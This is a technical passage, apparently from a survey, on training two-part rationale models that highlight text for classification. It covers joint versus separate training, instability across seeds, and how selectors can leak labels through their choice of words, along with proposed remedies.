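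$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid x)}\big[-\log p(y \mid m \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \text{KL}\big(q_j \parallel \pi\big) .$$

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong labels. In the second part, $q_j$ is the probability of selecting sentence $j$, $\pi$ is a target such as 0.1, and

$$\text{KL}(q_j \parallel \pi) = q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{\pi} + (1 - q_j)\ln\frac{1 - q_j}{1 - \pi} .$$

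For a target of 0.1, the penalty is 0 when $q_j$ is 0.1, 0.51 when $q_j$ is 0.5 and 2.30 when $q_j$ is 1. It is 0.11 when $q_j$ is 0, so it discourages ruling a sentence out as well as selecting too much. This should make the selector less likely to end up selecting nothing.

Because the formula applies to each sentence separately, it penalizes definite choices even when the selection has the right length. In a text of ten sentences, a selector that always picks the same single sentence selects exactly the right number but incurs a penalty of 2.30 + 9 × 0.105 = 3.25. A selector that gives every sentence a probability of 0.1 incurs no penalty, although it does not distinguish the sentences that matter from the rest. The selector therefore learns to make definite choices only where they improve predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, whose weight is set by $\beta$.

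In use, the model simply takes the sentences with the highest probabilities until it reaches the target share. This fixes the length of the highlight whatever the penalty did during training. Paranjape and colleagues did this for all the objectives they compared, which makes the following F1 scores easier to interpret:

| Training penalty | Movies | MultiRC | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
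| On every selected sentence | 78.6 | 59.7 | 38.9 |
| Only on length above the target | 81.8 | 61.7 | 44.7 |
| Information bottleneck | 84.0 | 62.1 | 46.3 |

The bottleneck gave the best score on all three, but more than half of each improvement came from the much simpler change of no longer penalising highlights that are already short enough. Jain and colleagues made the same change when they reimplemented Lei and colleagues' model.

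Paranjape and colleagues found REINFORCE "quite unstable" and trained with Gumbel-softmax instead. Their published formula adds one random number to the logarithm of the selection probability, but a choice between two options needs the difference of two random numbers. Taken literally, the formula would give a sentence with a selection probability of 1 a mask value above one half only 63 per cent of the time. This may be an error in the paper that is not in their code.

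One experiment added human marks to a quarter of the training texts and replaced the bottleneck term with a penalty when the selector disagreed with the marks. This raised F1 on MultiRC from 62.1 to 66.4, close to the full-text model's 66.8. Even a modest number of marks can therefore make up for much of what the selector fails to learn from labels alone.

### SPECTRA: a budget without sampling

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, removed the random draws. Their selector gives each word a score $s_i$, and a mask gets the total score

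$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_i s_i\,m_i + \sum_i r_i\,m_i\,m_{i+1} ,$$

where $r_i$ is a bonus for selecting two neighbouring words together. The best mask has the highest total among those that select at most $B$ words. Take four words with scores of 1.2, −0.1, 0.8 and −0.5, in that order, and a bonus of 0.3 for each neighbouring pair. With a budget of three words, selecting the first and third gives 2.0, but selecting the first three gives 1.9 + 0.6 = 2.5, so the phrase wins. With a budget of two, the first and third words win.

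The program goes through the text word by word, tracking whether it selected the previous word and how much of the budget it has used, so it doesn't have to compare every mask. Its running time grows with the length of the text multiplied by the budget.

The best mask still jumps when the scores change, so this alone would not provide a gradient. Guerreiro and Martins therefore use a method called LP-SparseMAP, which allows mask values between 0 and 1 and subtracts half the sum of their squares from the total. Without the bonus for neighbours, the solution has a familiar form:

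$$m_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ s_i - \tau)\big) .$$

The threshold $\tau$ is zero if the mask values already fit the budget, and otherwise just high enough to make them fit. With a budget of two, the four words get mask values of 1, 0, 0.8 and 0. Mask values between 0 and 1 change smoothly with the scores, so the program can compute exact gradients. Unlike sparsemax, whose weights must add up to one, this mask can give several words a value of one.

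With a budget of one, the threshold is 0.5 and the mask values are 0.7, 0, 0.3 and 0. This is the sparsemax result, and it selects two words despite the budget of one. In this relaxed form, the budget limits only the sum of the mask values, although Guerreiro and Martins describe it as a limit on the length of the highlight. The two limits agree when the scores are far enough apart. For example, if all four scores were ten times as large, the mask would select only the first word, with a value of one.

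### How unreliable joint training can be

All these models train the selector and predictor together, and the result can depend heavily on chance. Jain and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model on SST five times, changing only the *seed*, the number that determines the network's random starting values and random draws. When the highlight had to be a single span, F1 averaged .71 but ranged from .49 to .83. When the words could be scattered, it ranged from .47 to .84. The worst runs did about as well as guessing, while the best beat every run of Jain and colleagues' own method on that dataset.

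Jain et al. also found that the models of Lei et al. and Bastings et al. tended to collapse, selecting either the whole text or none of it. To get comparable results, Jain et al. had to impose a fixed length on the highlights after training.

The joint objective suggests how the selector can end up choosing every word or none. If the length penalty is too weak, selecting more words gives the predictor more information and adds almost no penalty, so the highlight grows until it covers the text. If the penalty is too strong, the selector drops words early in training, because the predictor can't yet use them and each one adds more to the penalty than it takes off the prediction loss. Soon the predictor receives only empty texts and learns to output the most common label. After that, no single word improves its predictions enough to offset the penalty.

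A milder version of the trap leaves the model with a poor highlight. Suppose the selector happens to pick "plot" in most reviews early in training, and the predictor learns to use the little information that word carries. If the selector then picks "wonderful", the predictor does badly because it has rarely been trained on that word, so the selector returns to "plot". Yu and colleagues named this *interlocking*, and Dai and Goebel see it as another form of their chicken-and-egg problem.

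Guerreiro and Martins independently confirmed the collapse for REINFORCE, with and without a baseline, and for Gumbel-softmax, and they too imposed fixed lengths on those models. The table gives each method's average F1 over five seeds, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. The scores for the first three methods are for scattered words.

| Method | SST | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | .76 (.71–.80) | .66 (.62–.69) |
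| REINFORCE with baseline | .78 (.76–.80) | .56 (.34–.64) |
| Gumbel-softmax | .70 (.67–.72) | .83 (.73–.92) |
| HardKuma | .80 (.80–.81) | .90 (.88–.92) |
| Sparsemax | .82 (.81–.83) | .89 (.87–.92) |
| SPECTRA | .80 (.79–.81) | .91 (.90–.92) |

Sparsemax and SPECTRA, which use no random draws, were accurate and consistent. The usual remedies for noise did not reliably help. Adding a baseline narrowed the range of results on SST but made results on hotel reviews worse, and Gumbel-softmax did better than REINFORCE on hotel reviews but worse on SST.

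HardKuma did well here, but Jain and colleagues measured an average of only .60 for it on SST. They had not tuned its settings, and when running the trained model they replaced its rule for choosing words with a fixed length. Guerreiro and Martins tuned it carefully and found that keeping the original rule was "critical". The two comparisons may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a poor result for one of these methods may reflect too little tuning.

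Highlights can also vary when the F1 score stays consistent. On beer reviews, HardKuma's overlap with human marks ranged from .00 to .90 between seeds, because some runs selected nothing. The *fusedmax* function, a version of sparsemax that favours neighbouring words, selected between 14 and 100 per cent of the text on SST with hardly any change in F1. SPECTRA's overlap on beer reviews stayed between .56 and .68. On hotel reviews, however, HardKuma's average overlap was higher, at .52 against SPECTRA's .37.

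### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid the joint problem in FRESH by splitting it into ordinary training tasks. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Train a support model.** This is a full-text classifier, trained on the labels in the usual way.
2. **Score the words.** Any method of assigning importance will do. Jain and colleagues tried gradients and the attention that BERT's classification token pays to each word in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the attention heads.
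3. **Cut the scores to a highlight.** Keep either the $k$ words with the highest scores or the unbroken span of $k$ words with the highest total.
4. **Train a new predictor.** Pair each highlight with the label of its text, and train a separate classifier on these pairs alone.

Take the review "The film starts slowly but the ending is truly wonderful", with the label positive. The support model reads all ten words. Suppose its attention gives them these scores:

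| The | film | starts | slowly | but | the | ending | is | truly | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .02 | .05 | .04 | .22 | .10 | .02 | .12 | .03 | .13 | .27 |

On SST, Jain and colleagues keep 20 per cent of the words, which is two for this ten-word review. The two highest-scoring words are "slowly" and "wonderful". The two-word span with the highest total score is "truly wonderful", at .40. If the developer has chosen spans, the program adds the pair ("truly wonderful", positive) to the new training set and does the same for every other review. The new predictor never receives the other eight words of this review.

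A new review goes through the same steps. The support model scores its words, the program cuts out the highlight, and the new predictor assigns a label from the highlight alone. A developer can also train a separate selector to imitate the highlights. Training this selector did not improve results by itself, but it lets the developer add human marks. Adding them helped a little on Evidence Inference and made no difference on MultiRC.

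The method relies on attention weights to choose the highlighted words, and these weights may badly misrepresent how the support model reached its own answer. The new predictor still can't use an excluded word such as "slowly", because it receives only the words "truly wonderful", without contextual vectors from the support model. Even random scores would preserve this guarantee, though the resulting highlights would be useless for predicting the label.

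The guarantee therefore covers only the new predictor. If the support model labels this review negative because of "slowly" and the new predictor labels it positive, the highlight "truly wonderful" faithfully explains the positive label but not the negative one. To get the guarantee, a company has to replace its existing classifier with the new predictor and accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

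Separate training removes the chicken-and-egg problem because the highlights are already fixed when the new predictor starts training. It also makes results steadier across seeds. On SST with attention scores, FRESH's F1 ranged only from .80 to .82. Separate training also has no penalty weights to tune, whereas Jain and colleagues had to search again for good settings of Lei and colleagues' model whenever they changed the highlight length.

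FRESH gives up feedback from the predictor to the selector. The support model learns which words are useful to a classifier that sees the whole text, and such a classifier may attend to words that mean little on their own. If the new predictor misclassifies "slowly wonderful", the procedure does not correct the selection.

### Learning from a larger model's selections

Dai and Goebel combine both kinds of training in REKD, which stands for rationale extraction with knowledge distillation. *Distillation* means training a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Here both are complete two-part models. The teacher first learns by joint training with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and the student then learns from the teacher and from the labels at the same time:

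$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} + (1 - \alpha)\big(\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{selection}} + \tau^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}\big) .$$

The student's own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}$ combines its prediction error with the squared difference between its highlight's length and a target length. The selection loss measures, word by word, how far the student's Gumbel-softmax values are from the teacher's. The prediction loss compares the two models' label probabilities, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients this loss has at high temperatures. Dai and Goebel set $\alpha$ to 0.3, so imitation has more weight than the student's own loss. Because the temperature falls during training, the student first learns roughly which words the teacher tends to select and later has to match its definite selections.

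They tested this on IMDb with highlights of about 10 per cent of the tokens. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over ten seeds:

| Model | Full text | Highlight, no teacher | Highlight, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

Both students did better with a tenth of the text and a teacher than with the full text and no teacher. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's highlights contain strong patterns that the small full-text models miss. However, distillation often helps ordinary classifiers too, so a fairer test would compare REKD with a full-text student that also learned from a larger model.

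Smaller models have more trouble with joint training and gain more from a teacher. Dai and Goebel trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and let them select 15 per cent of the image patches. The smallest model's accuracy was 96.8 per cent on whole pictures but fell to 79.7 per cent when it selected patches without a teacher, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points between seeds. With a teacher, its accuracy was 93.6 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

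Further runs with the same small model tested why the teacher helps. The model reached 93.0 per cent when it imitated only the teacher's selections, which is nearly the full gain, but 65 per cent when it imitated only the predictions, which is worse than having no teacher. A student that learned from another model of its own size reached 82 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from the quality of the teacher's selections and a small part from steadier training. These runs used pictures, and the proportions may differ for text.

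Dai and Goebel also turned off the student's own loss, so that it learned only by imitation. They note that this resembles FRESH, where the parts also train on selections made in advance. Accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.8 per cent, which suggests that feedback from the predictor helps, but only slightly when the selections are already good.

The teacher is absent when the model is in use, and the student's predictor reads only the student's highlight, so the exclusion guarantee holds for the student as it does for any other two-part model. But a student that imitates its teacher's selections will also copy their flaws. Dai and Goebel therefore recommend validating the teacher first, because a selector and predictor trained together can develop a code in which the choice of words conveys the label.

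## When the choice of words gives away the label

A selector could read a whole film review, decide whether it is positive, and highlight a single full stop if it is or a single comma if it isn't. The predictor would receive only that punctuation mark and could learn that a full stop means "positive". If every review contained both marks and the selector classified 90 per cent of reviews correctly, the model's accuracy would also be 90 per cent.

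The exclusion guarantee holds here, since only the punctuation mark reaches the predictor. But the selector has already classified the review, and highlighting a full stop doesn't explain how.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this kind of highlight a Trojan. Holvoet's master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (2025), lists other codes that would work equally well. The selector could take words from the beginning of positive reviews and from elsewhere in negative ones, or vary the number of words it takes. Readers would soon distrust highlighted full stops, but a code that used "film" for positive and "story" for negative would be much harder to notice.

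### How much a mask can convey

A text of 30 tokens has 4,060 possible highlights of exactly three tokens:

$$\binom{30}{3} = \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{6} = 4{,}060, \qquad \log_2 4{,}060 \approx 12 .$$

The choice of mask can therefore convey up to about 12 bits of information, and a positive or negative label needs only 1.

Stricter rules about the highlight's shape do not solve the problem. If the three tokens have to form an unbroken span, there are 28 possible masks, which can still convey 4.8 bits. A single token gives 30 masks, or 4.9 bits. In a beer review of 145 words, a highlight of 14 words can convey about 63 bits. The capacity falls below one bit only when the selector has just one possible mask and therefore no choice to make.

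These figures are upper limits. If the program deletes the unselected words and closes the gaps, the predictor no longer receives their positions and cannot tell some masks apart. But different masks usually leave different words, and the punctuation code does not use positions.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) reports an extreme case with pictures, in which Jethani and others (2021) found selectors that passed on one pixel of a handwritten digit and still reached 96 per cent accuracy. The brightness of one pixel reveals very little about the digit, but a selector that has seen the whole picture can encode the answer in the pixel's position. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

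### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues turn this problem into two definitions. Let $S$ be the set of selected positions, $x_S$ the words at those positions and $x_{\bar S}$ the unselected words. A selector has no *label leakage* if, for every highlight it can produce,

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S) .$$

The left side is the probability of label $y$ among all texts with those words in those places. The right side is the same probability among only the texts for which the selector chose exactly those words. In the punctuation example, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the left side is 0.5 for a full stop because full stops are equally common in both, while the right side is 0.9.

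*Feature leakage* is the same idea applied to the unselected words. A selector is free of it if

$$p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S) .$$

The two usually occur together, because the unselected words often contain evidence about the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate both with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their sum:

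| First feature | Second feature | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

A predictor that accounts for this selector's rule always gets the sum of the two features right, even though it sees only one of them. On its own, "first = 1" means the label could be 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first feature only when both are 1, so the predictor can infer that the hidden feature is 1 and the label is 2.

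Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each highlight depends only on the words in it. A single pair of texts can therefore prove that a selector leaks. For example, changing "superb" to "dreadful" proves leakage if it moves the highlight from the full stop to the comma, because the full stop is the same in both texts.

By this standard, even some selectors that use no secret code and choose reasonable words leak. An earlier section described one that keeps the word with the largest absolute value. It highlights "not" in "not good" but "superb" in "not superb", so a highlight of "not" also reveals to the predictor that the text contains no stronger word. Almost any selector that reads the whole text before choosing will leak a little. The definition is all-or-nothing, so it does not measure how much a selector leaks or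 whether the leak would mislead anyone.

### Why training rewards bad highlights

The joint objective rewards accurate predictions from short highlights, and a code satisfies it very well. A genuine highlight has to leave out some of the evidence, whereas a code can convey a judgement based on the whole text. Suppose the selector could reach 90 per cent accuracy by itself, and the best genuine ten-word highlights support 87 per cent. A code that highlights a single full stop would then score better on both accuracy and length.

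Oosterhuis and colleagues tested four existing methods on inputs made of ten binary features in five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. Since there are only 1,024 possible inputs, they could calculate closely how accurate a selector can be without leaking the label, for each number of highlighted features. All four methods beat that limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although two features can settle at most two of the five pairs (a feature equal to 0 settles its pair on its own). There are 45 ways to choose two features out of ten and only six possible labels, so the choice of features could encode the label.

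Liu and colleagues describe how such a code can start by accident. If the selector picks full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a weak sign of a positive label. The selector then lowers the loss by picking full stops in positive reviews more consistently, which makes the sign more reliable. This can happen even when full stops are unrelated to the label in the original data, so cleaning the data beforehand doesn't prevent it. Researchers call the result *degeneration*, a term that goes back to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) by Yu, Chang and others.

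*Interlocking*, which the previous section introduced, is a different problem because it doesn't require a code. Each network is well adapted to the other, so neither can improve by changing alone. Yu and colleagues give an example with two sentences, of which the first is more informative. Written as losses, their numbers are:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
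|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But if both networks start with sentence 2, the loss is 2. Switching only the selector then raises it to 10, and switching only the predictor raises it to 20.

To see why gradual training doesn't escape either, let $\pi$ be the probability of picking sentence 1. The average loss is $\pi + 20(1-\pi) = 20 - 19\pi$ with the predictor in the first column and $10\pi + 2(1-\pi) = 2 + 8\pi$ with the one in the second. If the better of these two predictors is always available, the loss is

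$$L^*(\pi) = \min(20 - 19\pi,\ 2 + 8\pi) .$$

This starts at 2 when $\pi = 0$, rises to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$ and falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. A selector that starts with $\pi$ below 2/3 will move back to sentence 2. Other numbers would also give a concave curve, because for any fixed predictor the average loss is a straight line in $\pi$, and the lowest of several straight lines can only bend downwards. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is concave in general, so a selector that consistently makes a poor choice can sit at a local minimum.

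Yu and colleagues also produced interlocking deliberately, using beer reviews. The first sentence of a review usually describes the beer's appearance, and only 0.2 per cent of the test reviews have their evidence about palate there. The researchers trained the predictor on first sentences alone before starting joint training for the palate rating. After 20 passes of pre-training, a model like Lei and colleagues' selected the first sentence in every test review. Its selections had an F1 score of 0.6 out of 100 against the words marked by humans, but its accuracy was 75.6 per cent.

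Interlocking may produce a highlight that contains real but weak evidence, and the predictor may use what the words mean. In degeneration, the choice of words itself conveys the label, and accuracy can remain high. Researchers do not always distinguish the two problems. Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, use "degeneration" for poor highlights that the predictor has overfitted to, and "failure" for highlights whose choice of words encodes the label.

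### Leakage in trained models

A widely used kind of evidence that selectors encode the label in their choice of words is weaker than it appears. Liu and colleagues trained a selector with only the penalties for length and scattered words, so it picked about 10 per cent of each beer review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments classified the reviews' sentiment about aroma with about 95 per cent accuracy, while a full-text model given the same fragments reached about 58 per cent. They conclude that the fragments contain little sentiment and that the predictor relied on trivial patterns in the selection.

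Memorisation explains the predictor's 95 per cent accuracy better than a code does. The selector received no feedback from the labels, so it had no reason to pick different kinds of words for positive and negative reviews. That accuracy also appears to have been measured on the training reviews, and Liu and colleagues report that this predictor generalised poorly to validation reviews, whereas a code that the selector applied consistently should work on new reviews too. With about 30,000 training reviews and 14 words in a typical fragment, most fragments would be recognisable, and a neural network could learn which label went with each.

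The 58 per cent is also an unreliable measure of the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text model had never trained on fragments. The experiment shows that a predictor can achieve a low training loss with nearly meaningless highlights. In joint training, such a predictor would give the selector little training signal to choose better ones.

Holvoet provides stronger evidence, because the model had not seen the test texts in training. The dataset, FEVER, pairs factual claims with Wikipedia documents that support or refute them. Nobody can tell whether a document supports a claim without knowing the claim, and a BERT classifier that read only the documents reached just 56 per cent accuracy on the test set. Holvoet then trained two-part models with a penalty for every word of the claim that the selector included.

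The best model selected 10 per cent of the input, all of it from the document and none from the claim, yet its test accuracy was 80 per cent. The whole document without the claim supports an accuracy of only 56 per cent, so the rest must have come from the choice of words. The selector may have signalled the label directly, or it may have revealed part of the claim by picking the matching words in the document, which would be feature leakage.

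The penalty forced these models to leave out essential evidence, so the result shows that leakage is possible, but not how often it occurs. Some models without the penalty behaved similarly, though. Depending on the random seed, models without it selected from 2 to 94 per cent of the claim, and some that selected 2 to 4 per cent still scored 75 to 77 per cent on the test set.

### Leakage without a shared code

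Training the two parts separately removes the feedback that lets them develop a shared code, but the selection can still favour one label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that methods that compute importance scores after training, including LIME and SHAP, can leak the label because they score words for or against a particular class.

Their example is a hospital discharge summary that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". Suppose the patient's chance of readmission, based on the full summary, is 55 per cent. A method that highlights evidence for readmission will give "denies" a low score and leave it out, because the word makes readmission less likely. The highlighted words, "chest pain", may then suggest a chance of 80 per cent. The highlight makes the label look more certain than it is, even though every highlighted word appears in the summary.

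If the method uses the true label to compute its scores, the highlighted words can predict that label better on average than the full text does. Jethani and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the scores depend only on the text. Using the model's predicted label instead of the true one therefore removes this average advantage, but the highlighted words can still overstate the evidence for the predicted label for individual patients.

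This problem can affect FRESH, which trains a new predictor on highlights from a separate support model. If the scores favour the label that the support model predicted, the highlights can contain traces of that prediction, which the new predictor can learn to recognise. Jethani and colleagues warn that any model retrained on selected inputs may pick up information from where the removed features were. FRESH's training does not reward the selector for encoding the label in its choice of words, but the predictor may still use such a pattern if one arises by accident.

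Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related problem, the *dominant selector*, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. The selector makes the decision itself and passes on words that lead the predictor to the same decision. One of their examples is an Amazon review that describes a book holder as strong and sturdy but a little too expensive. A selector that has already chosen "positive" could highlight only "strong, sturdy". This highlight is easy to understand, and almost any predictor would label it positive. But it hides the most interesting part of the decision, how the model weighed the praise against the price.

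These cases suggest two tests. To find a private code, a developer can give the highlights to an independent model and see whether accuracy falls. Holvoet does this with a full-text model and uses the drop in accuracy as a measure of unfaithfulness. In the experiment without the claim, validation accuracy fell from 82 to 49 per cent. A better independent model would be trained on randomly masked texts, as Jethani and colleagues recommend for evaluation, so that it could handle missing words. With enough training data, such a model estimates $p(y \mid x_S)$, the left side of the definition of label leakage, while the original predictor estimates the right side.

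Neither version of this test would detect the dominant selector, because an independent model also classifies "strong, sturdy" as positive. To find that problem, the developer has to change the unselected words and check whether the highlight changes. The leakage-free condition requires the selector to pass this second check, which is the last step of the checking procedure in an earlier section.

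### Remedies that change the training

Researchers have proposed many ways to discourage bad highlights. Most add a network during training and discard it afterwards, which preserves the exclusion guarantee. None ensures that the selector will not leak the label through its choice of words.

The 2019 paper by Yu, Chang and others adds a second predictor that reads only the words left out, and trains the selector to make this predictor fail. Highlighting only a full stop does badly under this rule, because the unselected words still include all the praise. But the selector can satisfy the rule by highlighting all the praise and a full stop, so the rule encourages complete highlights without preventing the selector from using the full stop as a code for the label.

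In experiments by Yu and colleagues, adding a third player made little difference on beer reviews. The overlap between the highlighted words and those marked by humans went from 65.9 to 66.7 for aroma and from 51.0 to 50.3 for palate. On film reviews, the overlap rose from 24.1 to 28.0.

Yu and colleagues propose A2R to address interlocking. The selector gives each word or sentence a soft attention weight. One predictor uses the whole text, weighted by attention, and the other uses only a hard selection based on the same weights. The selector learns from the first predictor's errors and from a penalty on the gap between the two sets of predictions.

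In the two-sentence example, even a small weight on the first sentence lets the soft predictor start learning from it. Yu and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the predictor, the loss for soft attention is convex, which suggests that training should not get stuck. When they pre-trained the predictor on first sentences for 10 passes, A2R's overlap on palate was 45.5, against 5.5 for the ordinary model. After 20 passes, both scored 0.6, and a version with soft attention alone also failed, despite the theory. Yu and colleagues suspect that the heavily pre-trained predictor had almost no gradient left to learn from.

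A2R does not rule out codes either. Its soft predictor encodes the whole text before applying the weights, so the contextual vector at a full stop can contain a summary of the review. The selector could put all its weight on a full stop in positive reviews and on a comma in negative ones. Both predictors could then be accurate, and the gap between them would be close to zero.

FR uses one encoder for both the selector and the predictor. Hu and Yu attribute the benefit to the two parts learning at the same speed. Sharing the encoder also means that the predictor's encoder is trained on full texts, including words outside the current highlights.

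Hu and Yu tested this remedy against two planted faults. One is the pre-training on first sentences. The other plants a code, by training the selector to include the first token of a review for one label and leave it out for the other, until this signal alone gives a chosen accuracy. They also tested their own method, G-RAT, in which a full-text model with noisy attention weights guides the selector early in training and the predictor later on. The table gives the overlap with human marks for palate:

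| Planted fault | Lei and colleagues' model | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor pre-trained for 10 passes | 5.5 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| Predictor pre-trained for 20 passes | 0.6 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| Code with 55% accuracy | 0.2 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| Code with 65% accuracy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| Code with 75% accuracy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

FR copes well with a badly trained predictor but poorly with a selector whose choice of words encodes the label. A selector that signals the label with 65 per cent accuracy ruins FR's highlights, even though the finished model predicts 85.7 per cent of the labels correctly. G-RAT withstands stronger codes but fails when the selector signals the label with 75 per cent accuracy.

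The same experiment also shows a weakness in judging highlights by their overlap with human marks. For the appearance rating, all three methods scored above 67 for overlap at every strength of the code. Hu and Yu point out that the first token usually belongs to the sentence about appearance, so a highlight that starts there matches the human marks whether or not the model is using the code.

**An attacker.** Liu and colleagues add a network that searches for highlights that fool the predictor. Their method, A2I, alternates between two steps.

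1. Train the attacker to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label.
2. Train the selector and predictor as usual, and also train the predictor to give equal probabilities to both labels when it receives the attacker's words.

The punctuation code is easy to attack because negative reviews contain full stops too. The attacker selects one, and the predictor outputs "positive". The second step then trains the predictor to be less confident when given a full stop. If the predictor relies on real praise instead, the attacker will often find none to select in a negative review.

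Liu and colleagues also ask what happens when negative reviews do contain some praise. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector picks a given sign of praise, and $P_2$ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker finds the same sign. With equal numbers of both, the predictor's loss is lowest when it treats the sign as positive with probability

$$f = 1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)} .$$

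If $P_2$ is no larger than $P_1$, this is at least 0.75, so the attack doesn't destroy the predictor's trust in genuine evidence.

However, the same calculation applies to a full stop. If the selector picks one in every positive review and the attacker picks one in every negative review, then $P_1 = P_2 = 1$ and $f$ is 0.75, so the code still gives the right label, but with less confidence. For praise that occurs in all the positive reviews and a tenth of the negative ones, $f$ is about 0.95. The attacker therefore makes real evidence more rewarding than a code, but doesn't rule the code out.

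The results fit this modest claim. For beer appearance, with about 10 per cent of the text selected, A2I raised the overlap with human marks from 48.8 to 57.8 and accuracy from 79.7 to 82.8 per cent. It improved the overlap in all nine settings on beer reviews, though in one the gain was only from 58.8 to 59.7. Liu and colleagues ran the text experiments with one random seed. Other models of this kind vary a lot between seeds, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. They also report that an attacker fools an ordinary model very often and an A2I model about half the time, roughly the level of random guessing. Some of the successful attacks on ordinary models may have used genuine remarks of the opposite sentiment rather than codes.

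Holvoet adds a loss that pulls the predictor's output towards that of a frozen full-text model given the same highlight. This penalises codes that only the trained selector and predictor share. The gap in accuracy between the two models fell from 7 points to 1 when 20 per cent of the text was selected, but rose from 3 points to 12 when 10 per cent was selected. These figures compare only the runs with the best validation accuracy, so the method's effect may simply vary from run to run.

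*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2022), by Zheng, Booth and others, argues that this class of models is not inherently interpretable. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that some earlier remedies are not guaranteed to prevent degeneration. The experiments with planted codes support that view. They do not show that ordinary training usually produces such strong codes, but a developer has no guarantee that it won't.

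### Selectors that cannot leak

A selector cannot leak the label if it chooses each word before reading it. Oosterhuis and colleagues build such a selector and call the method *sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR).

1. Start with every word hidden.
2. Use the words revealed so far to compute a probability of stopping. If the program stops, the predictor labels the text from those words.
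3. Otherwise, choose one or more hidden positions, again using only the words revealed so far, and reveal the words there.
4. Repeat up to a fixed number of steps, without ever hiding a revealed word again.

All the revealed words form the highlight. A word that is still hidden at the end did not influence any choice, so the highlight can't convey anything about it. This also extends the exclusion guarantee to the whole model. Replacing "good" with "superb" can no longer change a highlight of "not", because the selector never read "good". If the selector makes no random choices, any text with the same words in the highlighted positions gets the same highlight and the same label.

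The cost begins with the first choice, which is blind. The selector has seen nothing, so it has to start with the same position, or the same random choice of positions, for every text. This seems wasteful, but when every combination of words is possible, a leak-free selector that picks exactly one word can't do any better. Suppose there are two words, and it picks the first with probability $a(x_1)$ and the second with probability $b(x_2)$. Each probability may depend only on the word it selects, and they have to add up to one:

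$$a(x_1) + b(x_2) = 1 .$$

If we change the first word and keep the second, $b(x_2)$ stays the same, so $a(x_1)$ must too. The same argument applies to $b$. Both probabilities are therefore constant, and the selector's choice does not depend on either word. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that, under the same condition, every leak-free selector is equivalent to some version of SUWR. Real text does not strictly meet the condition, since some combinations of words never occur.

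The rule against hiding words again also makes highlights longer. If the selector reveals "the" and the word turns out to be uninformative, it still stays in the highlight because the next choice was based partly on it. The selector must also run once per step, so revealing a 14-word highlight in a beer review one word at a time takes 14 passes, while an ordinary selector needs one. Revealing several words together reduces the number of passes, but each choice is then based on less information.

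Despite these restrictions, SUWR predicted at least as well as four existing methods when Oosterhuis and colleagues tested it on six synthetic tasks with separate test data. They think leakage gives a model more ways to overfit, which would explain why methods that had beaten the theoretical limit on the ten-feature task did worse on new examples. One of those methods was REAL-X, which Jethani and others designed in 2021 to reduce leakage by adding noise to the mask. Since REAL-X still beat the limit, the noise had not removed the leak.

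On small pictures of clothing, SUWR revealed patches of nine pixels at a time. It correctly classified a pair of trousers from two patches and a bag from four, one of which was empty. The rest of the picture had no influence on the classification, even through the choice of patches. Oosterhuis and colleagues did not test the method on text, where starting without seeing any of the input is probably a bigger handicap because a reviewer can mention the palate anywhere, whereas the clothing always sits in the middle of the frame.

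## Whether the highlight is sufficient, complete and understood

A two-part model can apply its mask in the right place, develop no code, and still produce a highlight that is insufficient, incomplete or easily misunderstood. Suppose a restaurant review includes the sentence "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." The model highlights "very delicious" and labels the review positive. The exclusion guarantee holds, but another classifier might not call those two words positive on their own. The highlight also leaves out half of the praise. A reader may wrongly assume the model considered the whole review and found these two words decisive.

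### Sufficient for which model?

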